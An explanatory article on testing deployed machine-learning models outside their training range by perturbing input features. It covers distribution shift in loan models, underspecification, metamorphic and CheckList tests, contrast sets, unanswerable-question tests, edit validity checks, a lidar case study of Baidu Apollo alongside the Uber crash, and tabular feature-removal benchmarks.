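# Testing Deployed Models Outside Their Training Range by Changing Input Features

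## What does it mean to test a model outside its training range?

A machine-learning model is a program whose behavior comes from examples instead of rules written by a programmer. To predict which borrowers will repay, for example, a bank collects records of past loans, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside the model until its predictions fit those records. Models that read medical scans, steer robots or answer questions in ordinary language are built in broadly the same way. All of them can go wrong on inputs that differ from their training examples. One way to look for such failures is to change something about inputs that a model handles well and check whether its answers still make sense.

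Suppose a bank uses a model to estimate the probability that a loan applicant will default, based on the applicant's income, existing debt, type of employment, years in the current job and credit score. The bank approves anyone whose estimate falls below a cut-off. Each of these inputs is a *feature*, a describable property of the application. The lighting of a photo and the wording of a question are also features, even though they aren't usually recorded as separate values.

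### What held-out data can measure

Developers normally judge a model on held-out data. They set aside part of their records before training, say 10,000 loans out of 100,000, and afterwards count how often the model is right on them. This test catches a model that has only memorized its training examples, and it measures accuracy precisely. If the model is right on 90% of the 10,000 loans, the usual margin of error is about 0.6 of a percentage point.

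The held-out score is a precise estimate only for a similar mix of loans. Suppose the model is right about 92% of salaried applicants and 50% of self-employed ones, and that 1% of past applicants were self-employed. Its held-out accuracy is then 91.6%. If the bank opens a branch where 30% of applicants are self-employed, accuracy there is 79.4%, even though the model's accuracy on each group hasn't changed. If the old records had included no self-employed applicants, the held-out score would carry no information about them.

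The *training distribution* is the range and mix of inputs from which a model's training examples were drawn. An *out-of-distribution input* is of a kind that was absent from that distribution or very rare in it. *Distribution shift* is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. In *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?*, Kiefer and Mayock (2020) studied millions of records of American mortgages originated between 2004 and 2016. They found that both machine-learning models of default and the traditional statistical one could be very inaccurate on loans from outside the training period.

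Researchers disagree about what counts as "out-of-distribution". Some reserve the term for entirely new classes, as *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) notes, while others also include familiar classes in a new style or context. The definition above covers both. Large language models are harder to test because their training text is so vast that it is hard to show that anything was missing from it. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) avoids this problem by training a toy model from scratch on short stories written by GPT-4, which should contain no typos. For that model, a misspelled word is out-of-distribution by construction, and the share of misspelled words sets the size of the shift. Nobody can set up a commercial chatbot this way, so testers usually have to make a reasonable guess about which inputs are outside its training range.

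### Changed inputs and changed links

Write X for the features of an input and Y for the correct answer. The data a model meets then follow a joint distribution, which splits into two factors:

P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y | X)

P(X) describes which inputs occur and how often. P(Y | X) describes how correct answers depend on the inputs, such as the proportion of applicants with a given set of features who default. Either factor can change while the other stays the same.

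Statisticians call a change in P(X) alone covariate shift. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a classifier that learned to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to sort cartoons. A cartoon cat is still a cat, so the rule for the right answer stays the same. The new branch, with its many self-employed applicants, is another example.

A change in P(Y | X), often called concept shift, is harder to notice because the inputs may look the same as before. Rajan, Seru and Vig (2015), in *The failure of models that predict failure*, found one in subprime mortgages issued between 1997 and 2006. As lenders sold more of their loans to investors, they gained a reason to issue loans that rated well on the information investors could see, even where unreported facts pointed to a weaker borrower. As a result, the same credit score came to indicate a riskier loan.

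Often both factors change at once. *Probabilistic Rule Models as Diagnostic Layers* (Lesnik and Schäfer, 2025) compares American mortgages from 2006 and 2010, before and after the financial crisis. The default rate fell from 2.88% to 0.58%, mainly because banks had changed the inputs by turning away risky applicants. But for borrowers with credit scores below 706, a model trained on the 2006 loans predicted that 2.4% would default in 2010, and 2.77% did. Defaults had fallen sharply in this group too, so a bank tracking only the default rate could not have seen that its old model now underestimated defaults. The gap is modest, and some of it could be ordinary model error.

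How much accuracy a model loses to each kind of change depends on the data. *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) examines tabular data (rows and columns, such as census records). In 169 pairs of settings, a model lost more than eight percentage points of accuracy when moved from one setting to the other. A changed link between inputs and outcome accounted for over half of the loss in 87.2% of those pairs. One model, which used census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, scored 81.7% in California and 71.4% in Puerto Rico, and the researchers attributed 89% of that drop to the changed link. But changes in the inputs can do as much harm. When the researchers trained models mostly on younger Californians and tested them mostly on older ones, accuracy fell by 11.2 points, and they attributed none of that drop to a changed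 link.

In images and text, the inputs change more often than the link between the inputs and the right answer. People usually label a photo by looking at it, so nearly everything that decides the right answer is in the input, whereas a census row or a loan file leaves out a great deal that matters. In *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues analyzed 7,650 shifts in tabular data and found that changed links were more common than changed inputs, which they contrasted with images, where changed inputs dominate.

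The split is also less clean in practice than in the formula. If nobody over eighty applied for a loan in the training data, there is no old link for that group to compare with the new one. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that the existing measure of link change is ill-defined in such cases. Liu and colleagues restrict their comparison to the region where the two populations overlap.

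### What a tester can change

A *perturbation* is a controlled change to one or more features of an input. For example, if the model approves an applicant with an income of $60,000, debts of $8,000 and a permanent job, raising the debts to $12,000 is a perturbation, and so is misspelling the employer's name. To *toggle* a feature is to switch it between set values, or remove it, while holding the rest of the input fixed, for example by changing "permanent" to "self-employed" or leaving the credit score blank. If the model's answer then changes, that feature must be the cause, unless the model's answers vary by chance from run to run, as those of language models often do.

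Programmers also use "feature" to mean a part of a program. *Feature Toggles (aka Feature Flags)* (Hodgson, 2017) describes switches that let a team alter a system's behavior without changing its code, for instance by turning on a new checkout page for some customers. The tests described here change the input and leave the program as it is.

Testers can imitate a change in the inputs fairly directly by editing existing records. A bank that expects more self-employed applicants can take a thousand applications from salaried people, change their employment status to self-employed, and see what the model decides. The imitation may be poor, because real self-employed people differ from employees in more than employment status. The tester also still needs some basis for judging what the right decision would be for the edited applications.

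If the link between applications and repayment changes but the applications don't, running the model again reveals nothing, because a fixed model gives the same output for the same application. A tester could relabel some repaid loans as defaults and score the model again, but the drop in accuracy would only reflect how many loans the tester relabelled. No model could pass such a test in general, because no model can be robust to arbitrary changes in the link. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) makes this point and adds that a model has to learn of such changes afterwards, possibly from new labelled examples.

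Adding a hidden circumstance to the model's inputs partly solves this problem. When Liu and colleagues gave the income model that did badly in Puerto Rico one more census column, on how well a person speaks English, the drop in accuracy shrank from 10.3 points to 2.1. Much of what had looked like a change in the link between the inputs and income was due to the missing column. Once a hidden circumstance has its own column, a tester can change it like any other input, but this only helps with circumstances that somebody has thought to record.

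It also matters whether an input varies by accident or because an attacker changed it. Accidental variation includes typos, dim photos, blank fields and unusual applicants. An attacker looks for a small change that will make the model fail. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) calls resistance to accidental variation natural robustness and resistance to attacks adversarial robustness, and uses two medical image classifiers to show how much the tests differ. Researchers ran six attack methods, each at three strengths, against a classifier that detects kidney cancer in tissue slides. They trained the other classifier, which finds signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays, on images from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested it on American ones. Adversarial tests measure how a model performs on the worst input anyone could construct, however unlikely that input is to arise by itself.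 Tests of natural robustness, the subject here, measure how well a model handles changes that nobody designed to fool it.

### Equal scores, different models

A developer can't avoid most of this just by training carefully and keeping the model with the best held-out score, because many different models can tie for best. Suppose that nearly every past applicant with a long record in one job was also over forty. One model might base its estimates mostly on the job record and another mostly on age. The two would agree on almost all held-out loans, because job record and age are correlated there too, but they would disagree about a 33-year-old with twelve years in the same job.

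D'Amour, Heller and colleagues named this problem *underspecification* in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). A training pipeline (the data and the procedure that turns them into a model) is underspecified when it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data. The paper's experiments showed that these models are not interchangeable, although developers tend to treat them as if they were.

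In one experiment, the team trained 50 image classifiers on the same photographs with the same procedure, changing only the random seed, a number that determines chance elements of training such as the model's starting values. On ordinary held-out images, the models averaged 75.9% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points, so that score gave no useful basis for choosing between them. On pixelated images, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points, more than twenty times as large. If the scores followed a bell curve, models two standard deviations below and above the average would have scored about 15% and 24.5%. The team tested every model on the same images, so chance differences between test images cannot explain the spread.

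The spread among the 50 models is still relevant, because a developer could not have used the held-out scores to tell which one would perform best outside the training range. The 19.7% figure, however, should not be taken as a measure of image recognition today. The team also ran a test closer to the loan example, using 15 models that predict acute kidney injury from hospital records. They changed the time of day and the laboratory tests in the records and counted how many decisions flipped.

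Training many models from different random seeds and keeping the one that does best under stress may not be a reliable way to get a robust model. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) examines a strict kind of robustness, a mathematical proof that no change below a tiny set size can alter the model's answer. On a dataset of handwritten digits, seeds that did well on one test set also did well on a second, with correlations of at least 96.6%. On another dataset, Mars Frost, the correlation fell as low as 31.1%, so a seed that did well on one test set might not do well on another.

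The evidence on whether larger size resolves underspecification in language models is mixed. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) measured how much models that differ only in seed disagree about the next token. Larger models came to agree again late in training, while smaller ones never did. But agreement came more slowly and less reliably on infrequent words than on common ones, and a tester would expect trouble with rare material.

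A well-chosen perturbation can sometimes separate two models when held-out data cannot. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) formalizes the smallest stress test needed to decide between two such models.

### Testing a model already in use

Someone testing a deployed model wants to know how that one model behaves, and it stays fixed at least until its supplier issues an update. Unlike a developer who trains 50 models and compares them, the tester doesn't need to average over random seeds, and can use the model's ordinary performance as a baseline. Tamponi and colleagues treat such a baseline as a precondition of any robustness test. In their approach, evaluators first establish how the finished system performs under standard conditions, then measure how much perturbations change that performance. They tolerate less change where more is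 at stake, as in clinical decisions.

However, the tester may see only the model's outputs. An outside auditor of the loan model might get the decision without the estimate behind it. If the bank refuses anyone whose estimated risk of default exceeds 10%, a toggle that raises an applicant's estimate from 3% to 9% does not change the decision, so the auditor would miss a worrying shift. Auditors without access to the training data also cannot establish that an input was out-of-distribution, but they can report that the model failed on it, which is more useful for most purposes.

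Testers of a deployed model may have real traffic to work from. The bank can count how many of this month's applicants are self-employed and how often the credit score is blank, then choose perturbations to match, including combinations of features that nobody had thought to test. However, traffic alone will not show that the relation between the inputs and the correct answer has changed. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) constructs a case in which old and new inputs have the same distribution and differ only in this relation, so the change cannot be detected from the inputs. Detecting it requires the correct answers, which in lending can take years to arrive and never arrive for applicants the bank turned down.

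## How can a tester know what the model should do after the change?

When a bank tests its loan model on past loans, it knows which borrowers repaid. It has no such record for an application that a tester has edited. If the tester raises an applicant's debts from $8,000 to $12,000, the application no longer describes a real borrower. Software engineers call any way to decide whether an output is correct an *oracle*, and they call the lack of one the oracle problem.

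Testers usually reason about how the change should affect the model's output. They may not know the right probability of default for either version of a loan application, but they can be fairly confident that extra debt shouldn't lower it. If the model's estimate falls when debt is added, something has probably gone wrong.

### Checking two answers against each other

Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, proposed this approach for ordinary software. One of their examples is a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network. On a large network, it is hard to confirm that a route is the shortest. But if every link works in both directions, the shortest route from A to B must be as long as the shortest route from B to A. A tester can run the program both ways, and if the lengths differ, the program contains an error. The tester can also pick a point along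 the route and check that the shortest distances from A to that point and from that point to B add up to the total.

Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, define a *metamorphic relation* as an implication. For one original input x₁, one edited input x₂ and a model f, it has this form:

R_in(x₁, x₂) ⇒ R_out(f(x₁), f(x₂))

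Whenever the two inputs satisfy the relation R_in, their outputs must satisfy the relation R_out. If the outputs don't, the tester records a violation.

An *invariance test* uses a change that should make no difference. If T(x) is the input after the perturbation, the model passes when

f(T(x)) = f(x)

Some changes, such as misspelling the employer's name on a loan application, should not affect the model's output. When the output is a number, testers normally allow a small difference, because a shift from 3.00% to 3.01% is harmless. They require only that |f(T(x)) − f(x)| ≤ ε, where f is the model, x is the original input, T(x) is the changed input and ε is the tolerance.

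A *directional test* uses a change that should move the answer in a known direction. If f is the estimated probability of default and T raises the applicant's debts, the model passes when

f(T(x)) ≥ f(x)

The tester needs a reason to believe the relation, and that reason may turn out to be weak. In past records, other lenders may have already judged the people with large debts reliable. A model that learned this pattern would lower its estimate of default risk as debts rose, and it might predict the bank's past loans better as a result. A tester who counts that as a failure is making a claim about how the model ought to treat debt, and the bank may disagree.

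A model can pass a metamorphic test with a wrong answer, because it can be wrong in the same way twice. Cho and colleagues measured how often this happens by running about 560,000 metamorphic tests on three language models (GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2), using datasets with known correct answers. In about 27% of cases the model passed although its original answer was wrong. In about 11% it failed although its original answer was right, so it would have passed a conventional test on the original question. Metamorphic tests therefore work best as a supplement to labelled data, or as a substitute when there is none.

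### CheckList

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) presents CheckList, a method built around these relations. The tester draws up a grid with a row for each capability, such as coping with negation, names or typos, and a column for each type of test. Two columns hold invariance and directional tests. The third holds *minimum functionality tests*, which are short inputs with answers nobody would dispute. For example, a system that rates the sentiment of customer comments should rate "I didn't love the food" as negative.

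Templates let a tester produce many such sentences quickly. The tester writes "I {negation} {positive verb} the {thing}", lists words for each slot, and has a program combine them in every possible way. Five negations, ten verbs and twenty things give 1,000 sentences, and the tester has to decide the correct answer only once. A language model can help to fill the lists. For the gap in "I really ___ the flight", one produced words such as "enjoyed", "loved" and "regret", which the tester then sorts into positive and negative. Because sentences from one template are so alike, a thousand of them are much weaker evidence than a thousand sentences from a thousand customers.

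In November 2019 Ribeiro and colleagues tested the sentiment systems that Microsoft, Google and Amazon were selling. For the invariance and directional tests, which needed no labels, they edited real tweets to airlines. They counted an invariance failure only if the system's prediction changed and its probability moved by more than 0.1, and a directional failure only if the score moved the wrong way by more than 0.1. The table gives some of the failure rates they found.

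| Type of test | Change or example | Microsoft | Google | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invariance | Replace one place name with another | 7.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% |
| Invariance | Swap two neighbouring letters | 5.6% | 10.2% | 10.4% |
| Invariance | Add a random link or user name | 9.6% | 13.4% | 24.8% |
| Directional | Add a clearly positive phrase | 12.6% | 12.4% | 1.4% |
| Directional | Add a clearly negative phrase | 0.8% | 34.6% | 5.0% |
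| Minimum functionality | "The food is not poor." | 18.8% | 54.2% | 29.4% |
| Minimum functionality | "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." | 100.0% | 90.4% | 100.0% |

These figures are for products from seven years ago, built on technology that current language models have long surpassed, so they are no guide to what the three companies sell now.

The comparison with held-out accuracy is less dated. The team also tested BERT, a research model they had trained on movie reviews. BERT was right on 91.5% of held-out reviews containing some form of negation, but it failed on 84.8% of simple sentences with the negation at the end, like the one about the plane. As with the bank's self-employed applicants, a good average hid poor results on one kind of input.

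The grid also seems to help people think of tests. Microsoft's sentiment team, which already tested its product extensively, spent about five hours with the method and found many bugs it had not known about. In a separate experiment, 18 people each had two hours to test a model that detects duplicate questions. Those working unaided found 2.2 significant bugs on average, those given a list of capabilities found 5.5, and those given templates as well found 6.2. With only six people in each group, the difference between 5.5 and 6.2 could easily be chance, but both groups did far better than the unaided one.

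### Edits that should change the answer

Ribeiro and colleagues ran a simple fairness check on all three commercial systems, feeding them sentences such as "I am a black woman". The systems passed because they rated every such sentence as neutral. The team concluded only that the systems were not unfair enough to fail such an easy test.

In the extreme case, a model that ignores its input passes every invariance test. If f(x) = c for every x, then f(T(x)) = c = f(x) for any change T. A loan model that gave every applicant a 5% risk of default would be robust by this standard but useless. It would also pass the directional test on debts, because its predicted risk never falls.

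To catch such a model, a tester needs edits that change the correct answer. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) had experts slightly alter test-set examples by hand, usually in ways that changed the correct answer. The altered versions of an example form its *contrast set*. One example pairs a photograph with the true statement that two similarly colored dogs are face to face. Changing "two" to "three" makes the statement false.

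The team scored models by *contrast consistency*, the share of sets in which the model gets the original and every altered version right. If two inputs in a set have different correct answers, a model that always gives the same answer gets at least one of them wrong, so it earns no credit for that set.

The team built contrast sets for ten datasets and tested a strong model of the time on each. On movie reviews, BERT's accuracy fell from 93.8% on the originals to 84.2% on the altered versions, and its consistency was 77.8%. On a reading task that requires arithmetic, another model's score fell from 79.9 to 54.2, with a consistency of 39%. To check whether the altered examples were just harder or badly made, researchers who had not written them answered samples from four of the datasets. Their scores fell by 0.4 to 6.8 points, which suggests that harder or flawed examples account for some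 of the models' losses but not most of them.

Gardner and colleagues tested a parser, a program that works out which words in a sentence belong together. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the phrase beginning "with" belongs to "talks". In "They demanded talks with great urgency", it belongs to "demanded". The parser got both versions right in only 17.3% of such pairs. They concluded that it relied on the words before the phrase and almost never on the phrase itself. The parser would therefore have scored as very stable on an invariance test that changed the phrase without changing its role.

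Contrast sets take skilled labor. Most edits took one to three minutes each, but those for the parser took about fifteen. A good score also can't prove that a model is sound, since experts can write only a few of the possible variations. Edits that should change the answer are most informative when used alongside edits that shouldn't. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) uses both to test language models that grade other models' work. It rewrites an answer to clearly break the grading rules, which should change the grade, and also paraphrases the answer, which should leave the grade the same.

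### Edits that should leave no answer

Some edits leave a question without any correct answer. The model should then decline, ask for what is missing or point out the problem. If ⊥ stands for any response of this sort, the model passes when

f(T(x)) = ⊥

Many models have no way to decline to answer. A typical loan model returns a number for any row of data, even one with a blank credit score, so the tester can only check whether the bank's other software refers the application to a person. Language models can decline in words, and most tests of whether a model declines use them.

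A model that refused every question would pass all such tests, so each unanswerable question needs an answerable partner. Majmudar and Filatova (2026), in *Load-Bearing Context*, made such pairs from 53 puzzles from the United Kingdom Linguistics Olympiad. Each puzzle gives some sentences in an unfamiliar language with their English translations, and the solver must work out the rules and translate new sentences. For each example sentence, the researchers counted the questions that depend on a word found in no other example, then deleted the example with the highest count. In a puzzle on Pali, an ancient Indian language, one example contains the only occurrence of *hoti* ("is"), and two questions need it. In 46 of the 53 puzzles, at least one question could not be answered without a particular example.

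Three leading language models rarely declined to answer after such a deletion, even though they were instructed to do so when information was missing. But they often gave the correct translation, and it isn't clear that this was a failure. A model might have memorized the published puzzle or learned some Pali in training. It might also have worked out the missing word from a related form elsewhere in the puzzle, in which case the question was still answerable. Majmudar and Filatova acknowledge that their criterion is approximate, because it treats every string of letters between spaces as a separate unit.

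Deleting information is only one way to make a question unanswerable. The dataset used in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also contains mathematics problems with ambiguous information, unrealistic conditions, unrelated objects or no question. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) uses five types of unanswerable question: those with missing information, fabricated evidence, a value nobody can know yet, an invented entity or an impossible premise.

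The correct response is clearer for some of these types than for others. If a problem asks for the total cost of some apples but omits the price, the total can't be calculated. How a model should respond to an impossible premise is more debatable. A school problem about a snail that crawls at 60 miles an hour still has an answer, and many teachers would expect the pupil to give it. Golsefid's scoring gives no credit for a confident answer to an impossible question, and three of the four models tested nearly always failed on these questions. Some of the answers marked as failures may have reasonably accepted the premise.

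### When an edit changes the right answer by accident

All of these tests depend on the *validity* of the edit. An edit can produce an impossible applicant, such as a 19-year-old with thirty years in one job. It can also change the correct answer without the tester noticing, so a model that answers correctly appears to fail.

This happens often when programs edit language. On average, the models in Cho and colleagues' experiment violated 18% of tests, but the researchers examined more than 900 violations by hand and judged only 62% to be real faults. *LLMORPH* (2026), which describes the software behind the experiment, reports that the share of false alarms ranged from 0% to 70%, depending on the relation and the task. Bad edits were the most common cause. One program was supposed to add a harmless typo to "What is the capital of Chile?" but turned "capital" into "apitpul". In other cases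 the edit was sound but the software compared the outputs incorrectly, for example by treating two ways of saying that the answer was unknown as different answers.

Rerunning a failed test doesn't filter out bad edits. Cho and colleagues ran every failed test ten times in total. Of the false alarms caused by bad edits, 46% failed all ten times, compared with 21% of the real faults. A garbled question is still garbled on every run, so the model's answer tends to keep differing from its answer to the original question.

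People can check the edits before the test. In *Individual and Combined Effects of Synthetic ESL-Style and Typographical Variation*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) had two raters compare edited questions with the originals and a third settle disagreements. With few typos, 88.3% of the questions kept their meaning and the information needed to answer them, compared with 76.7% at the moderate level and 63.3% at the severe level. For rewrites that imitated the English of second-language speakers, the share ranged from 60.0% to 73.3%.

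Losses of this size can make a model look fragile when it isn't. Suppose a model scores 90% on four-option questions, and severe typos ruin 36.7% of them. If the model still gets 90% of the intact questions right and guesses at random on the rest, its score falls to about 66%.

Human raters who can see the original question already know what a mangled word is meant to be, so they may judge it more readable than it is. Raters may also be influenced by what they hope the study will find. *EST-PRM* (2026), which tests models that grade mathematical reasoning, guards against this by hiding the edit type and the models' scores from its three expert annotators. People are also slow, so they normally check only a sample.

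Entailment models are a faster alternative. They classify whether one text follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Golsefid requires that the edited problem entail the original, which catches an edit that drops or alters a fact. But the original doesn't have to entail the edited problem, so an edit can add a fact and still pass. "Anna picked 12 apples and ate 3" entails "Anna picked 12 apples", but she has fewer apples left in the first. Entailment models can also be sensitive to wording. When Cho and colleagues had language models judge entailment, the models failed 17% of the metamorphic tests, though some of those failures were presumably false alarms.

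Researchers increasingly use a language model to judge whether an edit is valid. In *Brittlebench* (2026), a model judge checked 2,400 edited questions and found that only five, or about 0.2%, had lost necessary information. The judge agreed with human annotators 94% of the time, but if people disagree with it on 6% of the edits, the true share of spoiled questions could be many times higher than 0.2%. When most edits are fine, a judge that approves nearly everything will agree with people most of the time.

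Judges can also be too strict. *FaithformBench* (2026) uses a panel of three models to check edits meant to make a reasoning step invalid. In seven of nine disagreements with a human, the panel rejected an edit that the human accepted, though nine cases are too few to establish much. A lenient judge accepts broken tests, which then count against the model, while a strict judge discards good ones. If the strict judge tends to reject the subtler edits, the remaining tests will be too easy.

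Golsefid's framework combines several of these checks. A language model wrote 5,673 edited versions of 100 grade-school mathematics problems, and each version had to pass a series of checks to enter the test. One check confirms that the numbers needed for the answer are still there. Most types of edit then go through the entailment check, after which a model judge looks for changes in meaning. Layout changes skip the entailment check because they leave every word in place. If a question is meant to be unanswerable, a judge must confirm that it is. Of the edited versions, 4,473 (78.9%) passed.

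The gates rejected a fifth of the candidates, but that doesn't show they rejected the right ones. No human checked a sample of the admitted questions. Golsefid acknowledges that the judges may be wrong or biased and recommends comparing them with human annotators. The scoring also has a potential conflict, because GPT-4o mini graded the responses to unanswerable questions and was one of the four models under test.

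Edits that should change the answer need different checks. Suppose a tester gives a model several documents about a company and changes its headquarters from Paris to Lyon in one of them. If another document still places it in Paris, the model can't tell which is right. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) therefore requires that every edited passage support the new answer and none still support the old one. It also checks that the new value is of the right type, that it would change a faithful answer, that no trace of the old value remains, and that the original passages contradict the new claim.

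### Stray points in a driverless car's laser data

Physical systems sometimes allow a more exact relation than language does. In early 2018 the software researchers Zhou and Sun tested the obstacle detection software in Apollo, the driverless-car system of the Chinese company Baidu. It uses lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses and records the surroundings as a cloud of points. The software first uses a map to discard points outside the drivable area, such as those from trees and buildings. A neural network then looks for cars, pedestrians and other obstacles among the remaining points.

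Nobody had labelled every obstacle in the recordings, but the design implies a relation. Let O be the set of obstacles that the software finds in a recording, and O′ the set that it finds after a tester adds a few stray points outside the drivable area. Since the software is meant to discard those points, every obstacle in O should also be in O′:

O ⊆ O′

The extra points might represent dust, an insect or sensor noise. To keep the check simple, Zhou and Sun compared only the number of obstacles and recorded a violation when O′ contained fewer than O. They ran the software on 1,000 frames that Baidu had recorded on real roads, with and without the extra points. Obstacles disappeared in 2.7% of frames with 10 added points, 12.1% with 100 and 33.5% with 1,000. A frame normally contained more than 100,000 points, so even 1,000 extra points increased the total by less than 1%. In one frame, adding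 10 points caused the software to miss a pedestrian it had detected before.

The relation comes from Baidu's own specification, so these violations are harder to dismiss than most of those found in language tasks. Baidu's engineers confirmed the error. Counting obstacles is a lenient check because it misses cases where one obstacle disappears and a false one appears elsewhere. But the original output may have contained false obstacles, and losing one of those would be an improvement. Zhou and Sun also left out the later stages of the software, which follow obstacles from one frame to the next and might have made up for a brief gap. They found a fault in one component but did not show how often a complete car would fail to brake.

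They reported the fault to Baidu on March 10, 2018. Eight days later, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Both systems used Velodyne lidar, which raised the question of whether Uber's software had missed her in a similar way.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the radar on Uber's self-driving car detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact, and its lidar detected her 5.2 seconds before. The software then kept changing its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. Each time, it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it could not predict that she would cross the car's path. It recognized the emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact, and its design ruled out emergency braking when braking could no longer prevent a collision. The NTSB's *Collision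 Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* gives the probable cause as the human operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone, and lists Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks among the contributing factors.

Zhou and Sun had no access to Uber's software, and their test only checks whether obstacles disappear, so it would not have exposed this failure. A more relevant test would have been to take a recording of a pedestrian at a crosswalk, move the crosswalk elsewhere on the map, and check whether the software still predicted that she would cross. According to the NTSB, the system's design did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, so a tester would have had to think of a case the designers had overlooked.

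## How are features changed by hand, one at a time?

The simplest perturbation test needs one input and one change. A tester takes a loan application, replaces a single entry and runs the model again. This is easy with tabular data, because each feature has its own column. A careful tester follows these steps:

1. List the features that may differ in use. For the loan model, these could include employment type, if the bank plans to open a branch in an area with many self-employed people, and the credit score, if the agency that supplies it sometimes fails to respond.
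2. Choose realistic new values for each feature, preferably from recent applications. If recent applicants had debts of up to $60,000, a test at $5 million would show little.
3. Take a real application, change one feature, keep the others fixed, and run the model on both versions.
4. Compare the two outputs, using an invariance or directional test where one applies.
5. Inspect any surprise. Check that the edited application still makes sense, try nearby values, and make the same change to other applications.

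*The What-If Tool* (Wexler, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2019) describes a free Google program for changing features by hand with little or no code. The demonstration uses census records and a neural network that estimates whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year. When the team raised one person's capital gains from $3,411 to $20,000, the network's score rose from 0.336 to 0.991. That seems reasonable, since people with large investment profits tend to have high incomes.

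The program also finds the most similar record that the model classifies differently. In this case, that record had no capital gains, which is harder to explain. To investigate, a user can run the model at ten evenly spaced values of the feature and plot the scores. For a single record, this plot is called an *individual conditional expectation* (ICE) curve. The network treated small capital gains as a sign of low income, but not zero gains or large ones. About 90% of the records listed no capital gains, so the network had few examples of small ones. A directional test that raised the gains from $3,411 to $20,000 would have passed, while one that raised them from zero to $3,411 would probably have failed.

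Another user, a researcher at a large technology company, used a sample of 2,000 records to examine a model already in production. For one feature that should have had a large effect, the curve was completely flat on every record the researcher looked at, so an invariance test on that feature would have passed. An unnoticed bug had kept the feature from reaching the model in live use.

### Choosing the new values

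Testers can pick new values one by one, or have a program shift a whole column by small random amounts. The usual method for numbers is to add Gaussian noise, which follows a bell curve:

x′ = x + ε, where ε ~ N(0, λ²σ²)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the column and λ sets the severity. If incomes have a standard deviation of $40,000 and λ is 0.1, about two-thirds of the changes will be smaller than $4,000.

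This works less well for skewed columns. A few very high incomes inflate σ, and a change of $4,000 matters far more to someone who earns $15,000 than to someone who earns $400,000. Noise also creates invalid entries in whole-number columns, such as 2.3 previous loans. Prakash, Bhattacharyya and colleagues at Wells Fargo (2024) address both problems in *Assessing robustness of machine learning models using covariate perturbations*. They adjust the noise to the spread of nearby values, so it is weaker where records are dense, and they round whole-number features after adding it. Because rounding cancels any change smaller than 0.5, those columns need stronger noise.

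Another method changes a value's rank (its quantile) instead of the value itself. PiML's *Robustness*, a guide to a Python toolkit for testing models, gives an example with ten values: 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 40, 40 and 50. The last 3 has a rank of 0.7, because 70% of the values are no higher. Adding noise of 0.12 raises the rank to 0.82, which rounds to 0.8, where the value is 40. This method only produces values that exist in the data, but here a small change in rank moved the value from 3 to 40. The test also assumes that the correct answer stays the same, which would be hard to defend if the column listed debts in thousands of dollars.

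Categories have no natural distance between them. PiML selects a share of the entries at random and redraws each one according to how common the categories are. Suppose three categories make up 30%, 30% and 40% of a column, and the tester redraws 30% of the entries. Some redraws return the original category, so the share that actually changes is

0.3 × (1 − 0.3² − 0.3² − 0.4²) ≈ 0.20

A tester who described this as a 30% change would overstate its severity.

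Random swaps can also produce records that make no sense. Prakash and colleagues warn against changing the season in a record without changing the temperature. When they swap categories, they allow only combinations that occur in the training data. This excludes impossible records, but also plausible new ones. If no past applicant was both self-employed and widowed, the method would never test such a person, even though one could apply at the new branch.

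Other edits imitate faults in the data supply. *Multi-Agent Debate* (2026), a paper on finding anomalies in tables, multiplies numerical columns by a constant and replaces some categories with "unknown". A bank's income column would be multiplied by a constant, one twelfth, if a supplier began sending monthly incomes instead of annual ones.

### Removing a feature

Many tabular models need a value in every column, so a tester who removes a feature has to replace it with something, such as the column's average, a zero or a label like "unknown". For a deployed model, the most realistic choice is whatever the live software inserts when the value is missing.

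Cheng, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *TabFSBench*, removed features from 12 datasets on subjects such as credit, heart disease and bicycle rentals. They tested models built from decision trees, deep-learning models, a general language model and language models adapted to tables. In some experiments they removed one feature at a time, and in others they removed several, either at random or in order of how strongly each correlated with the outcome being predicted. They replaced missing numbers with the average from the training data, and missing categories with the most common one. They didn't use zeros because zeros would have added an artificial shift. A bank whose software fills missing values with zeros should still test that case.

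The table gives some of their results for yes-or-no predictions with 40% of the features missing. The loss is a percentage of the model's original accuracy, and the ranks are out of 24 models.

| Model | Loss of accuracy | Rank with all features | Rank with 40% missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModernNCA | 27.1% | 1 | 24 |
| CatBoost | 10.5% | 2 | 4 |
| LightGBM | 19.2% | 5 | 21 |
| TabLLM | 4.2% | 9 | 3 |
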